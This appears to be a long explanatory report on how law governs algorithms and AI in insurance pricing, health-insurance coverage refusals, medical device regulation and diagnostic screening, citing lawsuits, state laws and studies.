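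Lawmakers and courts forbid insurers from using some factors, even when those factors predict claims. Insurers generally may not use race. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary individual premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ended different premiums for men and women from December 2012. As in lending, a model without a forbidden factor can still use proxies for it, such as a driver's occupation.

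Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, goes beyond the traditional standard and covers insurers' algorithms and their use of outside consumer data, such as credit records and shopping habits. An insurer breaks the law if its use of such data or algorithms correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses. Suppose a data source raises one group's premiums by 12% on average, while the group's claims are 8% higher. The insurer could use the higher claims to defend most of the increase, but would have to explain the rest.

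The state's Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to keep an inventory of these data sources and models, document how they test them for unfair discrimination, record the results and any steps taken in response, and report to the state. It does not prescribe a particular statistical test. The regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025.

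In September 2023, Colorado published a draft regulation that would require life insurers to test for racial and ethnic discrimination. Insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates across groups after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or a 5% difference in premiums, would require the insurer to test individual variables for the cause. A final version may since have replaced the draft.

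New York's Department of Financial Services explained how it applies existing law to insurance underwriting and pricing in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. Under this guidance, an insurer should first check whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. If it finds one, it should still search for a less discriminatory alternative that reasonably meets its needs. The department expects insurers to repeat the analysis at least once a year and not to rely solely on a supplier's assurance that a tool is fair.

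The New York approach seems better for customers because an insurer must do more than show that a factor predicts claims. Its weakness is that the letter doesn't specify how much accuracy an insurer must give up for a smaller gap, a problem lenders also face.

### Do algorithms narrow the gap or widen it?

The human lenders against whom models are compared also discriminate. Andrew Hanson and colleagues (2016) emailed American mortgage loan officers under names that suggested different races. A name associated with Black people reduced the chance of a reply by as much as a credit score 71 points lower would. An automated application form avoids this particular kind of discrimination because it responds to everyone.

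Automation appears to help most where staff have discretion that has little to do with risk. Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Financial technology lenders made about 17% of the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned businesses. Small banks also lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their process. Because of the guarantee, lenders barely had to predict repayment, so the study is evidence about access and human bias, not about credit-scoring models.

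Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) estimated that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid over $450 million a year more in interest than white borrowers of equivalent risk. An early draft of the paper reported that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. But the published version reported similar gaps in interest rates at both kinds of lender for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at algorithmic lenders for some government-insured loans.

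Little of the remaining racial and ethnic gap in mortgage refusals seems to come from loan officers. Neil Bhutta and colleagues (2025) compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that are not given applicants' race. Differences in credit scores, debt and other recorded risks explained all but one to two percentage points of the gap, and unrecorded risks explained at least part of the rest. If this is right, replacing the remaining human judgement would do little to narrow the gap, because the automated systems also approve Black and Hispanic applicants less often.

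A more accurate model can widen some disparities between racial and ethnic groups. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) simulated a switch from traditional statistics to machine learning in US mortgages. The new model rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as safer than the old one did, but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The switch slightly narrowed differences in approval between groups but increased differences in interest rates. A lender that measures only its approval ratio would miss the increase in interest rate differences.

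Language models add a risk that those studies did not cover. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave several of them real mortgage applications with race added at random. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the models to avoid bias nearly eliminated the difference in approvals. Those models are now old, but a lender can repeat the experiment on a current one in an afternoon. The lender would change only the applicant's stated race, or a name or neighbourhood that suggests it, and count how many decisions change.

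## Can AI refuse health insurance coverage?

In most of the United States, AI can recommend that an insurer refuse to pay for care. But in Medicare Advantage and more than a dozen states, a clinician must review the refusal if it rests on a medical judgement. (Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the government's insurance for people over 65 or disabled.) The largest gap is in plans that employers fund themselves, where federal law does not require a clinician to review the case until the patient appeals.

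### From a doctor's request to a refusal

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it, which the insurer requires as a condition of payment. For example, an insurer may require approval before a patient gets a knee scan that a doctor ordered.

1. The doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the diagnosis and the scan, usually with notes.
2. Software checks that the plan covers the patient and that the scan needs approval.
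3. It compares the request with the insurer's criteria, such as six weeks of physiotherapy first.
4. If the request meets them, the software may approve it with no person involved.
5. If not, a nurse or doctor normally looks at the file, asks for more information, and approves or refuses.
6. The insurer notifies the patient, who can appeal.

In claims review, insurers consider similar questions after the scan, when the bill arrives. They also review care while it continues, for example to decide whether to pay for another week in a nursing facility.

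Insurers have used fixed rules for parts of this work for years. Newer tools learn from an insurer's past decisions to predict the outcome of a new request, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF. These tools can also learn the insurer's old mistakes, because a wrongful refusal that nobody appealed looks the same in the data as a correct one.

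In the NAIC's 2025 survey of health insurers, 84% of the 93 companies used AI or machine learning. That figure includes uses such as disease management programmes, so it does not show how many insurers let AI recommend refusals.

Private plans must give a refused patient the specific reasons, the plan terms behind them and instructions for appealing. If the plan considers the care medically unnecessary, it must explain its clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge. Patients generally have 180 days to appeal. The plan must answer within 72 hours in urgent cases and within 30 days for other care not yet received. A patient who loses the appeal can usually ask an independent body for an external review. These federal rules do not require the plan to mention AI.

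### nH Predict

An older patient may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy after leaving hospital. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many weeks. Payerchin reported in a trade magazine in November 2023 (*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*) that the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million other patients.

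Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, saying he no longer needed the facility. By his family's account, they lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 20 days. His wife won an appeal, but after 40 days the insurer stopped again.

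Both men's estates sued in November 2023, and other patients joined them. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, threatened to dismiss staff who departed from it, and issued new refusals after patients won appeals. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive and critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, though individual stays could vary more if the target applied to the average.

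UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps families and care providers plan, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the health plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the refusal but denies the central allegations.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim took the allegations as true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He found that federal Medicare law overrode five of the seven claims. He let the other two proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The patients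 may therefore win without proving that the tool was inaccurate, if they can show that it made a decision the company had promised to leave to people.

Judge Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. If their account is true, UnitedHealth kept them from finishing the process by issuing new denials and by paying the few claims that had nearly completed it.

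In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. The company must also produce records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of staff who recommend post-hospital care, but it does not have to hand over the source code. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not settle whether the tool decides coverage. It cites a 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool caused it or that the extra refusals were wrong.

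The court had not certified a class by September 2026, so the case still covers only the named patients. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September she invited proposals for further extensions, so both dates may move. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit in Kentucky, where a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in August 2025.

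### PxDx

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler. It compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's rules do not accept. A company doctor then signs the refusals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

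Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors refused thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company also argues that the patients have no facts to support their allegation of an illegal scheme, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. A refusal can leave patients with the bill, but Cigna has pointed out that PxDx cannot stop a treatment because it works on bills for care they have already received.

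Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of the legal claims in March 2025 and let others continue. Three patients dropped out because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named. Patients evidently cannot tell from a refusal which system produced it, which is a strong argument for requiring insurers to tell them.

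According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge also considered the position of a medical director who merely "pushes the button". The surviving dispute is largely about whether pushing the button is enough when the plan gives the decision to a medical director. As in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the judge decided only whether the patients had a plausible case.

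Two named patients remain in the lawsuit against Cigna. The company has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August. The stipulation proposed 29 October for the patients' request to represent a class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of the refusals that people appealed were reversed, which news reports have described as a "90% error rate". UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says at least some of the data seems to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure is accurate, very little can be inferred from it about the refusals that nobody appealed.

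Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. For every 1,000 refusals, that means 120 appeals and about 96 reversals. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 9.6%, if the 880 refusals that weren't appealed were all correct, to about 97.6%, if they were all wrong.

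| | 12% appeal, 80% succeed | 0.2% appeal, 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 1,200 | 20 |
| Reversals | 960 | 18 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 9.6% | 0.18% |
| Highest possible error rate | 97.6% | 99.98% |

The right-hand column uses the 0.2% appeal rate alleged against UnitedHealth. Patients represented by some of the same lawyers alleged the same rate against Cigna, so the figure is probably a general estimate and not a measurement of either insurer's tool.

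Even the lower limits are based on the assumption that every reversal corrected a mistake. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a test result that was missing from the first request, and an insurer may pay a small claim to avoid an argument. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate among appeals above the error rate among all denials. But someone who is very ill or has no family to help may never appeal, even with an excellent case.

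An insurer can get a much better estimate by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. If they found 60 mistakes in 400 files, the true rate would probably lie between 12% and 19%. Similarly, for a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general had reviewers examine 250 prior authorization refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have been wrong, far fewer than the reversal rate suggests.

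### Who has to review a refusal?

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and they may not rely on an algorithm that ignores them. A health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. Guidance issued that year by CMS, the Medicare agency, allows insurers to use software to predict a patient's length of stay in post-hospital care, but not to end coverage on that prediction alone. They must first check the patient's current condition. These rules took effect after Lokken and Tetzloff lost their coverage in 2022.

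CMS also proposed rules on bias in these insurers' AI in 2024, but the Trump administration did not adopt them.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the model for much of what other states have done. Under it, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's tools must take account of the patient's medical history, treat people fairly and be open to state inspection, and the insurer must review their accuracy periodically. In 2025, four more states passed laws against refusals by AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's, for example, requires a health care provider to review each case independently before an insurer refuses it.

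Seven states followed in 2026, according to the industry association RISE, whose *AI health insurance laws* (2026) is the main source for the details of the 2026 laws below.

| Rule | In force | Who must review or decide | What it covers | Disclosure and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | A health professional | Refusals on medical grounds | No report specific to AI |
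| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Refusing, delaying or changing care | Tools open to inspection |
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional | Refusals on medical grounds; AI cannot be the sole means of refusing, delaying or changing care | Annual report on refusals aided by AI |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Refusing, delaying or downgrading a request | Written explanation of the criteria used |
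| Colorado, HB 1139 | January 2027 | A qualified professional | Refusals on medical grounds | Periodic accuracy audits |
| Georgia, SB 444 | January 2027 | A licensed provider, with a clinical peer's review | Refusals | No duty to disclose AI use |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 2027 | A reviewer using independent medical judgement | Refusals | Approval and refusal statistics; AI use disclosed to the state, providers and patients |

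Alabama's law, in force since October, requires insurers to disclose their use of AI and certify each year that they monitor accuracy and guard against discrimination. The new Illinois law applies from 2028 and deals with "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a bill as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service.

A "clinical peer" usually means a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the one who ordered the care, though definitions vary. The matching specialty matters to patients because a retired family doctor may be licensed but is not well placed to overrule a spinal surgeon.

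None of these rules stops software from approving care by itself, and Anthropic makes a similar exception for favourable decisions. State laws that cover only refusals leave a gap, because an insurer can keep sending a request back for more paperwork until the patient gives up. California and Iowa address this by covering delays as well. Most state laws apply only to questions of medical necessity. If the software decides that the plan excludes a treatment, a clinician may never see the request, even if the software has misidentified the treatment.

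A bigger weakness is that a rule requiring a doctor's decision does not specify how long the doctor must spend on it. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals at a rate of 1.2 seconds per claim. That would be hard to reconcile with Utah's requirement of independent medical judgement, but a regulator would need the time records to detect it. Washington's annual report should help if the state asks how often doctors overrule the software, since an insurer whose doctors almost never do so will stand out.

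The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers cumbersome, while keeping general consumer protections. KFF thinks this could cancel the state rules on coverage decisions. Those rules remain in force for now despite the president's executive order, as the National Health Law Program points out in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*.

### The gap in employer plans

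The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on benefits from private employers, overrides many state laws that relate to those benefits. States can still regulate an insurance policy that an employer buys. But many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and states mostly cannot regulate these self-insured plans.

The state laws above apply to employer plans that bought insurance, but not to self-insured plans. If about two-thirds of the 156 million people with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, roughly 100 million people cannot rely on any of these laws. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* overstates the number by putting all 156 million outside state law. Two colleagues whose cards name the same insurer may have different rights, probably without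 knowing it.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means for AI. Under its existing rules, a plan must consult a health professional when it decides an appeal that depends on medical judgement. It does not have to consult one before the first refusal, so this safeguard protects only the small share of patients who appeal.

The remedies are also weak. A patient who wins in court normally gets the benefit the plan should have paid, and sometimes legal fees, but no compensation for getting sicker in the meantime. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses 1,000 treatments costing $5,000 each. If 12% of the patients appeal and all of them win, the plan pays $600,000 and keeps $4.4 million. Most managers would not set out to do this, but on these figures they have no financial reason to look for the mistakes.

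Employers must also act in workers' interests and monitor the companies they hire. KFF finds that courts have rarely applied this duty to health plans. But the Labor Department sued one large claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without judging each one, and the settlement included a fund for patients.

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews an article in which law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes a way around ERISA. States would regulate the software as a product instead of regulating the benefit plan. A developer would have to prove that its tool works before selling it, much as a maker of high-risk medical devices does, and monitor it afterwards. New state offices with statisticians and health researchers would check the evidence, and patients could sue. Oliva argues that ERISA does not block general product safety laws, even when a benefit plan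 buys the product.

The idea is good, but its legal footing is uncertain, as Oliva accepts. In 2016 the US Supreme Court held that Vermont could not make self-insured plans report their claims data. In 2020 it let Arkansas regulate what drug-benefit managers pay pharmacies. A court could liken Oliva's proposed law to either state's. The law would be harder to call general if it covered only tools for deciding health benefits. Oliva also expects it to reach Medicare Advantage plans if courts read ERISA broadly. That looks optimistic after Judge Tunheim's ruling that federal Medicare law overrode most of the patients' state claims.

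### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization. It made fewer than 400,000 prior authorization decisions in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million by Medicare Advantage insurers. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began to expand its use of prior authorization through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

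CMS has hired technology companies to review requests for certain outpatient services it considers prone to overuse or fraud. These services include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A doctor can ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays. The companies may use AI to approve requests, but a licensed clinician must review any recommendation not to pay. A doctor can resubmit a refused request or discuss it with the company's clinician, and can appeal if Medicare then refuses the claim.

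The payment terms are the most contentious part. Each company receives a share of what Medicare saves when the company turns down care. CMS adjusts that share for measures such as speed and the experience of doctors and patients. If the share were 10%, a company would earn up to $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 implant and nothing by approving it. The company also pays the clinician who is supposed to catch its mistakes. CMS could remove much of this conflict of interest by paying a flat fee per review, with a deduction for each wrongful refusal that outside auditors find.

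Wasteful health spending is a real problem. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and a change in patients' medical needs is unlikely to explain a 40-fold increase.

CMS has to evaluate the pilot's effects on quality and spending and publish the findings. Its evaluations of earlier pilots mostly appeared more than a year after launch, so a reliable evaluation of WISeR's first year is unlikely before 2027. Early savings figures would not show whether refusals were justified, because Medicare saves the same amount whether a refused knee operation was necessary or not.

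### Faster approvals and faster refusals

Insurers' best argument for using software is that it speeds up approvals. Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 94% of requests in 2023, and software that can approve a request in minutes spares many patients days of waiting. Software is also more consistent than human reviewers, who make many mistakes too. In the 2022 report, the inspector general also found that 18% of the refused payment claims met the rules, and traced most of those refusals to staff errors and badly set up claims systems. Many insurers have pledged that medical professionals will review refusals on clinical grounds.

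Doctors object that insurers use software that has not examined the patient. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 61% feared that AI was increasing refusals, and 29% said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. The association campaigns against prior authorization and the answers are self-reported, so these figures are better evidence of doctors' experience than of how often AI is wrong. Good software also lets an insurer refuse requests with little effort, while each appeal can take a doctor's office an hour.

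AI tools may reduce that imbalance. KFF describes some that draft appeals from a patient's records and plan documents. If they raise the appeal rate from 12% to 50%, careless refusals will cost insurers much more, but the same tools can also produce persuasive appeals for unnecessary care.

Insurers and doctors disagree less than it seems, because the benefits insurers claim come mostly from quick approvals, while doctors complain mostly about refusals. Reviewing the refusals carefully would not cost much. If a physician paid $150 an hour had spent 20 minutes on each of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, the reviews would have cost $160 million, or about $5 for each person in Medicare Advantage.

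## When may AI decide on diagnosis and treatment?

In the United States, software that advises a clinician often doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as long as the clinician can check the reasons for the advice. The FDA generally regulates software as a medical device if it reads scans, handles emergencies or gives patients medical advice. It lets a few devices diagnose patients by themselves. But states license doctors and therapists, and some bar AI from doing those professionals' work without their involvement.

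### Advice that a doctor can check

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
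3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up care after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. It is still a device, because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, whether the test cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or what drove the advice.

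The examples below assume that the doctor can check the basis of the advice wherever the software allows it.

| Software | Does the FDA enforce its device rules? |
|---|---|
| Estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Yes, because the decision is urgent |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | No |
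| Makes the findings from the scan itself | Yes, because it analyses an image |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Yes, because the decision is urgent |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | Yes, because the user is not a professional |

Before 2026, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The FDA now also tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold, as Hooper Lundy explains. A single recommendation is convenient for doctors, but they can agree to it without having to choose between options, as they would with a list.

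The FDA excludes urgent decisions because automation bias worsens when people have no time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". A prediction for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and a 90-day estimate of surgical risk does not, so the developer of a three-day warning has to guess whether it counts.

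The bigger weakness is that the test concerns what the software allows a doctor to do, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may never open the explanation. Developers also generally decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, so a hospital should assume that nobody outside the company has checked an exempt tool, and review it before use.

The EU's rules are stricter as written. The EU generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and an outside body must usually assess the software before it is sold. The European Commission has proposed lighter rules for some of this software.

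### Devices that act alone

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Most of these devices assist a clinician. The best-known exception is a system now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. In a trial by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), it detected 87% of the patients who had the disease and cleared 91% of those who did not. It looks for only this condition, in people with diabetes, and its result is either a referral to an eye doctor or an instruction to come back in a year.

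Regulators cannot use the same tests for a language model that answers any medical question, because the range of questions is too large. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on another approach. The agency would rate a device by how independently it acts, from giving information to working unsupervised, and by how much harm a wrong output could do (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Developers would then show the device's competence somewhat as doctors show theirs, first on standard tests and then on real cases, for example in shadow mode. Tools for patients might need stronger controls because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

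Exams work for doctors partly because someone who answers 200 questions well can usually handle similar ones. A language model with the same score may fail on a case that no doctor would find hard, so the tests on real cases matter more. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would move some of the risk to the first patients. None of this is policy yet, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion only. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

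### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A tool can work as its developer intended and still harm patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% if the score had treated equally sick patients alike.

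The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. But Black patients had less access to care, and cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this problem, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Excluding race from the algorithm's inputs did not prevent it. Before the algorithm was used, reviewers would have had to check whether the score predicted what the hospital wanted to know. They could then have compared Black and white patients with the same score on direct signs of illness, such as uncontrolled blood pressure.

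The remedy did not require new data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained two models on the same records, one to predict total costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 27% in the chronic-conditions model.

### The duty to look for discrimination

A federal rule now requires part of such a review. Under 45 CFR 92.210, hospitals, insurers and other health organisations that receive federal money must not use "patient care decision support tools" in ways that discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart for triage.

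The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), adds two duties that began in May 2025. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using these tools. The cost algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would apparently have had to examine it even though it left out race. The two duties would not cover a tool that used only postcode and past spending, but the general ban would.

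Many tools fall outside the definition, according to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*. For example, scheduling software that double-books patients it predicts will miss appointments may make one group wait longer, but it does not support a clinical decision.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a court struck down other parts of the same regulation, which concerned gender identity, but the rest survives, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In July 2026, however, the health department, HHS, removed disparate impact from its separate regulations on race, colour and national origin. It did so without inviting comments and with immediate effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). A hospital must therefore still look for risky tools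 and reduce the risk, but a patient may find it harder to challenge an unintended racial gap like the one the cost algorithm produced.

### What AI did in the Swedish trial

The best evidence for giving AI a real task in diagnosis comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

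*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an AI system that assigned low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two. The system also gave the radiologists decision support, but it did not decide whether a woman had cancer. Radiologists read every mammogram and decided which women to recall for more tests.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the AI sent about 90% of exams to a single radiologist and the rest to two. That works out to about 110 readings per 100 exams, 45% fewer than the 200 needed when two radiologists read every exam. The trial measured a 44% reduction.

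| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues published the last two rows in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the increase as a real benefit, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A fall in the cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence. Those were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

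*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews another prospective study, in which AI by itself found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04. Radiologists read those mammograms too, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. AI would save American clinics less work than Swedish ones, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, and federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret it.

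### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Under malpractice law, a doctor must act as a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would. The law has no general exception for AI advice, and few courts have dealt with cases involving it. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analysed in *JAMA* when doctors who use AI could be liable. They concluded that a doctor who gives standard care is generally not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else, but that one who follows the AI's advice to depart from standard care risks liability if the patient is harmed.

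A cautious doctor therefore has reason to follow AI only when it confirms the usual treatment. Patients then miss out when the AI is right and usual practice is wrong. Such cases may be common if results like those of the Microsoft diagnosis study hold up in clinics.

Jurors may push doctors toward following the AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, and 73% did when the AI had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this may follow up every flag, especially since few patients will sue over an unnecessary test. If one flag in ten is real, 90 of every 100 flagged patients will then have tests they don't need.

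The share of jurors siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when they also learned how often the AI's flags were false. A hospital should therefore keep its tools' false-alarm rates on file and have doctors record why they rejected a flag. Standards will also change, and refusing to use a proven tool could become negligent once most competent radiologists use it.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. That seems right for faults that a doctor cannot detect. It is less persuasive for exempt software, because the exemption depends on the doctor being able to check the advice. A doctor who never checked it has a weak case for blaming the developer.

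### State limits

States restrict AI most clearly in mental health care. The rules below had all taken effect by January 2026, and a company should check for newer ones in every state where it has patients.

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois | AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions; a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts; fines of up to $10,000 |
| Nevada | Companies may not present an AI system as able to provide mental health care; fines of up to $15,000 |
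| Utah | Mental health chatbots may operate, but must disclose that they are AI |
| Texas | Practitioners may use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient |
| California | AI may not imply that it is a licensed health professional |

Federal and state policy can conflict. An FDA pilot includes the company Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Illinois would presumably not allow that without a therapist. Utah permits AI to renew prescriptions, but most states have no equivalent policy.

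### Where there is no clinician

Requiring a clinician to make the decision protects only patients who can see one. More than 120 million Americans live in areas the federal government considers short of mental health professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that generative AI could expand care in underserved communities, and that badly calibrated rules would delay it. The Chamber's members include companies that sell such tools, but their interest does not determine whether the argument is sound.

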